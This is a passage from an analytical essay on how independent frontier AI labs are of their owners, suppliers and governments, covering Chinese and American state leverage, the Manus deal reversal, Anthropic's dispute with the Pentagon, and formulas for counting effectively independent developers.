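The experiments fit this, since the traits generally didn't pass between models built on different base models. Labs that train from scratch start with their own random parameters, so DeepSeek probably couldn't pick up Claude's hidden traits from lists of numbers, though it could still pick up habits visible in Claude's text. Hidden traits are more of a concern when a developer builds on a rival's open model and then trains it on outputs from the same family, even if EU law treats that developer as the provider of a new model.

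Links between models don't necessarily match links between their owners. In tests by Lee and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3's answers were closer to GPT-4o's than Phi-4's were. Phi-4 came from Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor and openly used OpenAI's models to generate training text, while DeepSeek had no known tie to OpenAI. A user who wanted a second opinion on GPT-4o's answers might have done better to ask Claude or Gemini, whether DeepSeek-V3 was distilled from GPT-4o or trained on much of the same web text. But judging whether DeepSeek could keep up without OpenAI would require knowing which explanation is right.

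## Government direction of AI labs in China and the United States

DeepSeek has no known tie to OpenAI, but it is under the same government as Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also share a government. If a government can stop any release by the labs under it, those labs fail the test of decision independence even if they compete hard, as do the two hypothetical companies under one ministry.

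The table answers the same five questions for both countries. The two governments' formal powers are more alike than one might expect, and the largest difference is in how a company can resist them.

| Can the government... | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| appoint or remove a lab's leaders? | Not under any general law, though a golden share can carry a board seat | Not under any general law |
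| block a release or a sale? | Yes, by refusing registration or a foreign takeover | Yes, through export controls or a veto on foreign takeovers |
| command work? | Probably, under broad intelligence and mobilisation laws | Possibly, under the Defense Production Act |
| withhold inputs? | Yes, through state finance and pressure over chips | Yes, through federal contracts and perhaps through a lab's suppliers |
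| lose to a company that refuses? | Rarely in court, sometimes in bargaining | Sometimes in court |

The US and Chinese governments can each sometimes force out a chief executive without the legal power to do so. In 2009, the Obama administration forced out the head of General Motors by threatening to withhold bailout money (Milhaupt and Zheng 2015, *Beyond Ownership*). In China, Jack Ma gave up control of the payments company Ant in 2023, a little over two years after regulators stopped its listing.

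### How the Chinese state can reach into a company

China's Company Law (Article 18 since the 2023 revision) provides for Chinese Communist Party organisations inside companies, and the party's constitution calls for one wherever at least three members work. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before managers take them. In a private company, the committee's official task is to guide and supervise the company in obeying the law, and no statute lets it dismiss the chief executive or veto a model, though it gives the party a permanent channel into the company. Nearly every large Chinese company has such a committee, so its presence at a lab does little to distinguish that lab from the others.

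A golden share is a small state holding with special rights. China's 2017 rules on internet news services provide for such holdings as "special management shares", with the holder's rights set out in the company's articles or a contract. In 2021 a state-linked company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and could appoint one of its three directors. The social network Weibo disclosed to American investors that it had similar terms, including a veto over some content decisions and some future fundraising. The board seat and the veto matter far more than the percentage, because a 1% holder would normally have no power in a vote. However, these shares mostly concern media businesses, and a veto over news content does not cover model training.

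A different set of rules lets the government block a release. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company whose public chatbot could influence opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice the regulator tests the model before launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, labs had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. A model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The measures exempt models that a lab doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so they don't give the regulator a general veto over training.

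The Chinese government reviews foreign deals under the Foreign Investment Law of 2019 and security-review measures from 2021. The office that does this is part of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. Article 35 of the law makes the office's decisions final, so a company can't appeal to a court. American law gives the buyer only slightly more protection. The president can block a foreign takeover on security grounds, and courts can't review that decision, though a federal appeals court held in 2014 that the company must at least be allowed to see the unclassified evidence. In 2019 an American review committee made the Chinese company Kunlun sell the dating app Grindr, which Kunlun had already owned for years.

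The Chinese government may also have begun to control who can invest in a lab. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* relays a report that American investors now need approval to invest in Moonshot, StepFun or ByteDance. If this second-hand report is right, the government can block American investment in any of the three.

Chinese law is least clear about what the government can order AI labs to do. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation to support intelligence work, but it does not specify whether that could include training a model on government orders.

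### State money in DeepSeek and its rivals

The hedge fund of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the lab until June 2026. DeepSeek then raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, on unusual terms, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). Most investors, including Tencent and the battery maker CATL, had to buy into a partnership that Liang manages, which gave them no votes and bars them from selling for five years. Only the state-backed AI investment fund bought shares in DeepSeek directly, with votes. Reuters could not independently verify the press report of these terms, according to stol.it's *DeepSeek sammelt bei erster Finanzierungsrunde Milliarden ein*.

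*DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026), from the newsletter CIW, concludes that a company doing business with DeepSeek is effectively dealing with Liang and the Chinese government. But it puts the state fund's contribution at only about 1 billion yuan, which buys roughly a quarter of one percent of DeepSeek at the valuation it gives of $52 billion to $59 billion. Liang held more than 80%, so the fund's Shapley-Shubik index, which measures its power to decide a shareholder vote, was 0. Tencent, which paid ten times as much and got no votes, also had an index of 0. A contract could give the fund a veto or a board seat. CIW mentions an "outside seat", but the terms it then describes are voting rights and freedom to sell.

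State investors returned in October, when some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined DeepSeek's funding round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Liang's stake fell from 81.65% in June to 67.4%, according to registry filings cited in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026).

Those two percentages limit how much of DeepSeek the state can have bought. If Liang's stake fell only because DeepSeek issued new shares, the buyers received about 17.5% of the enlarged company, since $81.65\% \times (1 - 0.175) \approx 67.4\%$. This fits the reported price, because 100 billion yuan is about 17% of the $86 billion valuation. State institutions shared the round with technology companies and several billionaires, but even if they had bought all of it, they would own less than 18% of DeepSeek.

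Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes to change a company's articles, raise capital or approve a merger. If Liang's votes match his 67.4% stake, he can still do all of these alone, but issuing another 1.1% in new shares to somebody else would take him below two-thirds. He would still win ordinary votes, but he would need an ally to change the articles. He may have more votes than his stake suggests, because he also manages the partnership through which others invested.

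Much of the state money in Chinese AI labs comes from cities. In March 2025, state investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu together promised Zhipu (now Z.ai) 1.8 billion yuan. A Shanghai state investment company had backed StepFun a few months earlier. Alibaba's stake in Moonshot was once larger than any known state stake in a leading private lab.

### The unwinding of Manus

The Chinese government used its power over foreign deals in the case of Manus, which makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as market research). The company started in China, and The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that it moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore after an American venture firm invested. Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion, and the sale soon closed.

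Chinese regulators began reviewing Meta's deal to buy Manus in January, and in March they barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country. On 27 April, the NDRC prohibited foreign investment in Manus and ordered the parties to cancel the sale. Small (2026), in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*, describes the inquiry as concerning export controls and technology-transfer law. Manus had registered abroad, but IBTimes UK cites a report that its development teams were still in Beijing and Wuhan, which is presumably why China could enforce the order.

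Meta complied with China's order to reverse its $2bn deal with Manus, although a person briefed on the decision had told the Financial Times that the order was mostly a warning and that a completed deal was hard to undo. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported that Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus by June. On 11 August, Manus announced that it was becoming independent again. It said it had to "comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Some users stood to lose data in the separation.

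Meta gave way even though it had maintained that the purchase was lawful. It is an American company, but Chinese advertisers are among its large customers, and the founders' freedom to travel was also at stake.

The Manus case shows that the Chinese government can reverse a sale, even one between a company registered in Singapore and an American buyer. It is weaker evidence of control over frontier training, because Manus wasn't a frontier developer. When it launched in 2025, its agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The order also kept Manus out of a large American group, which increased the number of separate companies as they are usually counted.

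### Why ownership is a poor guide to control in China

Milhaupt and Zheng argue that the Chinese state has less control over the companies it owns, and more control over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest. In their account, large companies of both kinds succeed by staying close to officials and helping with official goals, and officials provide cheap credit, subsidies and protection in return.

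When two state-owned liquor makers set minimum prices in 2013, China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) called in their executives for "interviews" and warned them that they were breaking competition law. It might have done the same with private companies, and the state didn't instruct the liquor makers' boards as a controlling shareholder would. The NDRC had used the same method on cooking oil producers in 2010. It had no formal power over their prices, but it interviewed their executives three times and at one of the interviews ordered them to freeze prices for four months, which they did.

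A private owner could also lose the company itself. In 2009 Shandong's provincial government wanted the private steelmaker Rizhao to join a state-owned group. Rizhao's owner, Du Shuanghua, objected repeatedly and moved 30% of the assets into a company listed in Hong Kong, but the state group still acquired 67%.

Milhaupt and Zheng also found that the founders or controllers of 95 of China's hundred largest private companies were current or former members of party or state bodies such as the People's Congresses. This is weaker evidence, because these bodies have little power and may simply invite anyone who gets rich. All of the evidence is more than a decade old, and none of it concerns AI.

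If Milhaupt and Zheng are right, the size of the state's stake in DeepSeek hardly matters, since an official could summon Liang to an interview whether or not the state held shares. But their argument also counts against treating all Chinese companies as one. A state that struggles to direct the companies it owns can't easily run a dozen private labs, and companies that win favours from officials are influencing the state as well as obeying it. Milhaupt and Zheng say explicitly that the government does not have unbridled control over private companies.

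### Are China's labs one actor?

On politically sensitive questions, Chinese labs are close to being a single lab. All of them must satisfy the same regulator before launching a public chatbot, so a user who asks five registered models about the Tiananmen Square killings should expect five evasive answers. The government could also send every lab the same order and enforce it through travel bans, registration and access to money. The American allegation that officials probably knew about distillation is weak evidence of government direction, because they could have known about it without directing it.

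In most other respects the labs behave like rivals. After DeepSeek released a very cheap model in May 2024, Alibaba cut some of its prices by up to 97% and Baidu made two of its models free. The labs also compete for staff. CIW reports that DeepSeek researchers left for Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent, and that Liang raised outside money mainly to offer those who stayed shares with a clear value. Tencent hired from DeepSeek and invested in it in the same year. The labs also differ in how they release models. Liang told investors that DeepSeek would keep publishing open models, while Alibaba and ByteDance have kept some of their strongest models closed.

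Local governments compete too. The cities that invested in Zhipu wanted an AI company's offices and jobs, and Hangzhou, already home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, was bidding for part of a lab based in Beijing. Three cities bid for the same lab, which suggests that the central government has no single plan for the industry.

There is occasional evidence of government pressure on training itself. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. Training kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the model. The following month, the newspaper reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop buying one type of Nvidia chip. The state was clearly interfering in how labs obtain compute. But DeepSeek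 was able to reply that the plan didn't work, and a department of a single organisation doesn't normally respond to an order from the top that way.

These observations are compatible if the state could direct every lab on any matter it cared about enough but leaves most matters to them. How much this largely unused power reduces the labs' independence depends on which probability one is worried about.

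Suppose five labs each have a 10% chance of agreeing to help with some abuse of power, independently of each other. All five agree with probability $0.1^5$, or 0.001%. Now add a chance $q$ that the state orders all of them to help and none can refuse:

$$P(\text{all help}) = q + (1-q)\,p^n$$

With $q = 1\%$, the chance that no lab refuses is about 1.001%, a thousand times higher than before. The chance that at least one lab helps rises from 41% to just under 42%. So a power that the state uses one time in a hundred leaves ordinary competition almost unchanged but accounts for nearly all of the risk that no lab refuses. Chinese labs therefore count as several when the question is whether Chinese customers have a choice of models, but probably as one when the question is whether any of them would hold out against their own government.

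Of course, nothing in the formula is specific to China.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic refused the American government's demand that it drop two restrictions on the use of Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year defence contract worth up to $200 million. The contract prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Department of War (the administration's name for the defence department) told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

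On 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it still refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence work. Or he might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies give priority to national defence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly declined on 26 February.

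The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. This ban threatened Anthropic much more than the loss of its contract, which was worth perhaps 2% of its 2025 revenue per year. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are defence contractors. If they had followed the ban strictly, Anthropic could have lost its cloud suppliers and its main sales channels in the same week. A government can therefore attack a lab's operating independence indirectly, by giving orders to its partners.

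Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation violated the statute it was issued under, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Anthropic won four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

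The government first argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. It abandoned that argument because Anthropic has no access to models inside national security systems. Anthropic also can't technically enforce its two restrictions or see how the department uses Claude. That left the claim that the department couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin thought the government's conduct contradicted this claim, because Hegseth had suggested that the company was so essential that he might conscript it, days before he called it a risk.

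But the court left the department free to stop buying from Anthropic. A government lawyer had already said the department would finish phasing out Claude by 30 September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label*.

Anthropic then lost a parallel case. The department had also designated it under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and challenges to that designation go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September, two of the three judges upheld it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that they considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory influence it through updates. The judges also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed the problem. The National Law Review's *D.C.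 Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) points out that under this reading the government doesn't have to show hostile intent, so it could use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way.

That designation is still in force for the defence purchases it covers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

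Anthropic refused and kept its two restrictions. It also avoided the wider ban and later went public at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, but it lost the customer. A smaller lab might not have survived a month of uncertainty about whether its suppliers could keep dealing with it.

The refusal also didn't deny the military a frontier model. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns. If each of $n$ labs independently agrees with probability $p$, the probability that a government finds at least one willing lab is $1-(1-p)^n$, which rises with each additional lab. One independent lab can prevent an abuse of power only if the government needs that particular lab or the others also refuse. Employees of OpenAI and Google did file a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, but they did so in a personal capacity.

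### The order to suspend Claude Fable 5

The US government also took a released model off the market. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't sort its customers by nationality within hours.

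Anthropic said in a statement that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards, and it argued that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the demonstration showed. This is the account of a company defending its product, and the government may have known more than it told Anthropic. Still, Anthropic obeyed an order it thought mistaken. It had refused Hegseth's demand to change a contract, but breaking export-control law can be a crime.

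The episode showed that the American government can block a release, which it did within a day and without a hearing, using a law meant for exports. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. A strict reading of the definition of decision independence would then put OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three labs at the top of the rankings, in the same position as the companies under the invented ministry, because all three are subject to the same export-control law.

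I would not go quite that far, because the order applied to only one lab while its rivals kept selling, and the suspension was temporary. By November, Anthropic had a newer Fable model at the top of the rankings. Nobody has tested in court whether the government could issue the same order to every lab at once.

### A voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, though Trump described it as "morally binding".

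The accord formally leaves every signatory as independent as before, because each can withdraw. But withdrawing might have consequences, and a company that needs federal contracts or remembers what happened on 12 June may be unwilling to risk them.

In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). The appointment gives the labs one official to deal with, which could make it easier for the government to make the same request of all of them, though it doesn't by itself create a legal power to stop a model.

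### Orders that leave no record

All of these cases became public because somebody resisted or because the effects were impossible to hide. Suppose a ministry makes 100 requests of its labs, which quietly obey 95 and resist five, and the newspapers report only those five disputes. An outsider who studied every known case would conclude that labs always resist, even though they resisted only five of the 100 requests.

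It is hard to compare government direction of AI labs in China and the United States by counting known conflicts. Anthropic could sue, publish the government's demands and get a judge to examine the record. A Chinese lab has much less to gain from a public fight, so a lack of known conflicts in China could mean that officials rarely make demands or that labs rarely refuse them. American labs can also comply without telling the public, especially when the work is classified. A lab that guesses what officials want may never receive an order.

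The public learned of the June directive because Anthropic had to switch off a product that people were using. If the directive had concerned a model still in training, Anthropic could have obeyed it without customers noticing.

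## How to turn partial dependence into a number

Most ties between frontier developers are partial. Google owns about 13% of Anthropic, and SpaceX supplies perhaps a third of Anthropic's compute, so Anthropic is neither wholly separate from these companies nor part of them. Someone counting developers can treat each tie as either a full merger or nothing, or can use a formula that allows fractions.

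### Merging developers that share a tie

To count by rounding, an analyst draws a dot for every developer and every investor, and a line for every stake. The analyst picks a threshold and erases the lines for stakes below it, then merges any developers still connected by a path of lines and counts the groups.

The table does this for five American developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta. It includes stakes held by technology companies but not by investment funds.

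| Smallest stake that counts | Developers merged | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Any known stake | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI | 2 |
| 4% | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (and SpaceXAI, if Google still owns 4% of SpaceX) | 2 or 3 |
| 10% | Anthropic and Google | 4 |
| 20% | None | 5 |
| A majority of votes | None | 5 |

The labs are the same in every row, but the count ranges from two to five. Under the loosest rule, Amazon connects OpenAI to Anthropic, and Google connects Anthropic to SpaceX. Microsoft and Nvidia also own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the two would still be connected without Amazon. Only Meta is separate, and it would be connected too if the rule included index funds, which own shares in both Meta and Alphabet.

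*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) divides the industry into two blocs, one with Microsoft backing OpenAI and the other with Amazon and Google backing Anthropic. Amazon's purchase of about 5% of OpenAI in 2026 was enough to merge the blocs under a 4% rule, even though it gave neither lab any power over the other.

This happens because the rule doesn't account for how dependence weakens along a chain. Suppose Alder owns 10% of Birch, and Birch owns 10% of a third invented developer, Cedar. Alder's indirect claim on Cedar's profits is only 1%, but a 10% rule puts all three in one group. Requiring a direct tie between every pair in a group would prevent this, but it doesn't always produce a single grouping. Google owns shares in both Anthropic and SpaceX, which aren't known to own shares in each other, so Google could be grouped with either but not both.

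A majority-vote threshold has the opposite fault. It would count five developers as separate even if one investor held 49% of the votes at each and nobody else held more than 1%.

The choice of ties matters as much as the threshold. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, built a public network of AI organisations from more than 13,000 documents. After filtering, it has 4,520 organisations and about 37,000 links, which cover supply, partnerships and regulation as well as ownership. One link records that ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence. Merging everything with a link would therefore put a Chinese developer in the same group as most of the American ones. (Cen and colleagues built the network to find dependencies and chokepoints, and they don't suggest using it this way.)

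Researchers must choose what to count as a single organisation. Cen and colleagues point out that there is no standard definition, and in their analysis they treat DeepMind, Alphabet and Gemini as Google.

The links seem fairly accurate. Cen and colleagues checked 50 by hand, confirming 45, finding one with the wrong status, and failing to verify the other four. Missing links are a bigger problem, because the network leaves out private deals and relies mainly on English-language pages, which probably hurts its coverage of Chinese labs most. Links can also go out of date, since each reflects the tie when its source document was published. One still lists Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology as exclusive, though the exclusivity ended in April 2026.

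### Counting in fractions

An effective number needs no threshold, but its value depends on which result the fully independent developers are supposed to match.

The simplest version measures how evenly users are spread. If developer $i$ has a share $s_i$ of users, the effective number is the inverse of the concentration index:

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Five developers with 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of users count as $1/0.285 \approx 3.5$ developers. Five with equal shares would count as 5. The formula assumes that size is what matters and that the developers are otherwise unconnected. The modified index for common ownership removes the second assumption. For Alder and Birch with a shared 10% investor, it gives $10{,}000/5{,}061 \approx 1.98$ developers.

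Jost argues in *Entropy and diversity* that raw indices of this kind don't behave as a measure of diversity should, which is a reason to take the inverse. Suppose five of ten equally large developers close and their users split evenly among the other five. The chance that two random users rely on different developers, a common index, falls only from 0.9 to 0.8, while the effective number falls from 10 to 5.

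User shares are the wrong input for some purposes. A lab with 5% of users can refuse to help with a power grab just as well as a lab with 40%, so someone worried about power grabs might give every lab equal weight and look at how the labs' decisions or mistakes are related.

Suppose $n$ labs each estimate how dangerous a new model is, and a regulator averages the estimates. Each estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two labs have correlation $r$. The variance of the average is then

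$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

With $m$ independent labs it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Six labs with a correlation of 0.4 therefore count as $6/(1+5\times0.4) = 2$ independent labs. Adding more labs would raise $m$ only slightly, because $m$ can never exceed $1/r$, which is 2.5 here.

The formula comes from survey statistics, where ten interviews in one village are less informative about a country than ten in different places. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) traces it to work by Leslie Kish in 1965 and applies it to five language models that classified the same software. With a correlation of about 0.52, the five models were equivalent to roughly 1.6 independent ones.

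Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.41 independent judges. A larger group of six frontier models counted as 1.9, and adding five small open models raised that to 3.8. But the majority vote of this mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the original three. The small models made different mistakes from the frontier models but also made more of them, so a high effective number does not guarantee good checking.

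The average correlation also doesn't show which labs fail together. Suppose six labs form two sets of three, with identical models inside each set and no relation between the sets. Of the 15 pairs, six have a correlation of 1 and nine have a correlation of 0, so the average is 0.4 and the six labs again count as 2. If each lab has a 10% chance of some failure, all six fail together 1% of the time. Now suppose instead that all six labs share one outcome with probability 0.4, and otherwise their outcomes are independent. Every pair then has a correlation of 0.4 and the effective number is still 2, but all six fail together 4% of the time.

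### Discounting labs that resemble each other

Ecologists had a similar problem: six species of barnacle are less diverse than six species that have little in common, but most indices give both groups the same score. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, solve it by giving every pair of species a similarity $Z_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. If $p_i$ is the share of species $i$, one version of their measure is

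$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_i \sum_j p_i\, Z_{ij}\, p_j}$$

The denominator is the average similarity of two individuals picked at random, where each species has a similarity of 1 to itself. Both earlier formulas are special cases of this one. If all the other similarities are 0, it becomes the inverse concentration index. If shares are equal and every two different species have the same similarity $r$, it becomes $n/(1+(n-1)r)$.

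Take four developers with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of users. If they have nothing in common, they count as 3.3. If the two largest have a similarity of 0.5, the count falls to 2.4. If only the two smallest do, it falls to just 3.1, because few users rely on either. (Leinster and Cobbold's full measure has a setting for how much the small members matter, and they recommend plotting the result for every setting.)

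The formula gives the same result whether a user enters identical members separately or as one. A user who assigns DeepMind and Google a similarity of 1 therefore doesn't have to settle whether they are one organisation or two.

The formula also doesn't merge a chain of developers into one just because each is tied to the next. A rough test gives the five American developers equal weight and uses stakes as similarities, with 0.13 between Google and Anthropic, 0.05 between OpenAI and Anthropic because of Amazon, and a guess of 0.05 between Google and SpaceXAI. The five then count as 4.6 developers, whereas the loosest threshold rule gave a count of two from much the same ties.

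But a similarity of 0.13 for a 13% stake is only a convention, and such choices can reverse a conclusion. Leinster and Cobbold compared butterflies in the canopy and the understorey of an Ecuadorian rainforest. When they treated all species as completely different, the canopy was at least as diverse at every setting. When they gave species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, a value they admit was arbitrary, the understorey was more diverse at most settings. They argue that diversity depends on which characteristics one cares about. Anyone measuring the independence of AI labs therefore has to choose between ownership, suppliers and shared errors before calculating anything.

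### Failures with a common cause

Correlation measures how often failures coincide, but it doesn't explain why. Reliability engineers have studied the causes because a backup pump is useless if the same flood stops both pumps. They call failures with a shared cause common-cause failures. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work and date its first guideline to 1975.

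*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) distinguishes the cause of a failure from the coupling factor that lets the cause reach several components. An earthquake at TSMC's factories would be a cause, and the labs' shared need for TSMC's chips would be the coupling factor. Nobody can prevent the earthquake, but a lab can weaken the coupling by buying chips from another manufacturer.

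The engineers' most common model needs only one extra number. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) attributes it to Fleming, who later worked with Mosleh and others on *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989), a manual for the American nuclear regulator. The beta factor, $\beta$, is the fraction of each component's failures that come from a cause which stops the whole group. If each of $n$ developers fails with probability $p$, the chance that all fail is approximately

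$$\beta p + \bigl((1-\beta)p\bigr)^n$$

If five developers each fail independently with probability $p = 0.2$, all five fail with probability $0.2^5 = 0.00032$. If a tenth of each developer's failures instead come from a shared cause that makes all five fail together, the probability is $0.02 + 0.18^5 \approx 0.0202$, about 63 times higher, and the shared cause accounts for almost all of it.

To turn this into an effective number, find how many independent developers would all fail equally often:

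$$m = \frac{\ln 0.0202}{\ln 0.2} \approx 2.4$$

The correlation formula gives a higher count of 3.8 for the same five developers, because their failures have a correlation of only about 0.08. The higher number is right for someone who averages the labs' judgements, and the lower one is right for someone who needs at least one lab to keep working.

Adding developers barely changes the lower number. A hundred of them would still count as 2.4, but halving the shared fraction for the original five would raise their count to 2.8. The same calculation applies when a government might order all its labs to help. If there is a 1% chance of such an order and a 10% chance that each lab would agree on its own, five labs count as about two.

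Good values of $\beta$ are hard to find. *Per-State Signatures* gives a range of about 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher values for components that share their environment, design or maintenance. AI labs share chips, training data and governments, and nobody designed them as backups for each other, so their $\beta$ is probably above that range for many kinds of failure, though this is a guess. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out that even in engineering, people usually know a lot about how often a component fails but very little about how often several fail together. Engineers can estimate $\beta$ from a checklist of design features, but there are few past failures to calibrate a similar checklist for AI labs.

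The beta-factor model also assumes that a shared cause makes every component fail. A fault in Google's TPUs would affect Google and Anthropic but not labs that use only Nvidia's chips. The alpha-factor model handles this by assigning separate probabilities to failures that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. It needs more data, so the shortage of records is a bigger problem.

### Nine developers and four counts

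For each meaning of independence, the next table applies a rule to the nine developers that appear in at least one of the 2026 rankings. "Yes" means the developer passes the rule.

- **Decision:** no rival, investor or supplier can order or block its training or releases. (Governments come in below.)
- **Operating:** it could lose its largest outside provider of compute and keep its place on the list.
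- **Incentive:** neither the developer nor its controlling owner holds more than 5% of another developer on the list or gets more than 5% of its revenue from one.
- **Technical:** its models don't derive from a rival's or share an unusual number of errors with them.

An entry is "documented" if filings, published contract terms, official findings or tests support it directly, and "inferred" if drawing it from such evidence takes some guesswork.

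| Developer | Decision | Operating | Incentive | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes (documented) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | No (documented) |
| OpenAI | Yes (inferred) | Unknown | Yes (inferred) | No (documented) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (documented) | Yes (inferred) | No (documented) | No (documented) |
| SpaceXAI | Yes (documented) | Yes (inferred) | No (documented) | No (documented) |
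| Meta | Yes (documented) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Unknown |
| Alibaba | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | No (inferred) | Unknown |
| Moonshot AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | Yes (documented) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Z.ai | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Count** | **7 to 9** | **5 to 9** | **3 to 6** | **2.1 to 5.8** |

The low end of each of the first three ranges is the result if every unknown is a no, and the high end is the result if every unknown is a yes.

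Some entries need explaining. OpenAI's decision entry is only inferred because the public wording of its contract leaves some doubt about whether Microsoft could delay a launch. Its operating entry is unknown because it has added suppliers since the last available figures. Rolfes (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports from leaked accounts that OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion for compute in 2025, about half of its spending that year. Moonshot and Z.ai have investors whose veto rights, if any, aren't public. DeepSeek's parent is a hedge fund, which could own shares in a listed rival such as Alibaba.

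A yes-or-no rule works badly in the technical column. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, compared with about 0.2 among small open models. A yes-or-no rule would fail Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on that basis, even though their models still provide some separate checks. The count therefore uses Leinster and Cobbold's formula with equal weights. If every pair of the nine developers has a similarity of 0.42, the nine count as 2.1 independent developers. If only the four tested developers resemble each other, and the other five resemble no other developer, the nine count as 5.8. Both figures assume that errors in picking the better of two answers are typical of errors on other tasks, which nobody has shown.

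If a government's power to block a release counts, all nine developers fail the decision test, and grouping them by government leaves two groups, one American and one Chinese. No other entry in that column can change the count by more than one.

If the list includes only the three developers within five points of the lead in November, the counts are 3 for decisions, 2 or 3 for operations, 2 for incentives and 1.6 for technical independence. All three answer to the American government, so counting by government gives 1.

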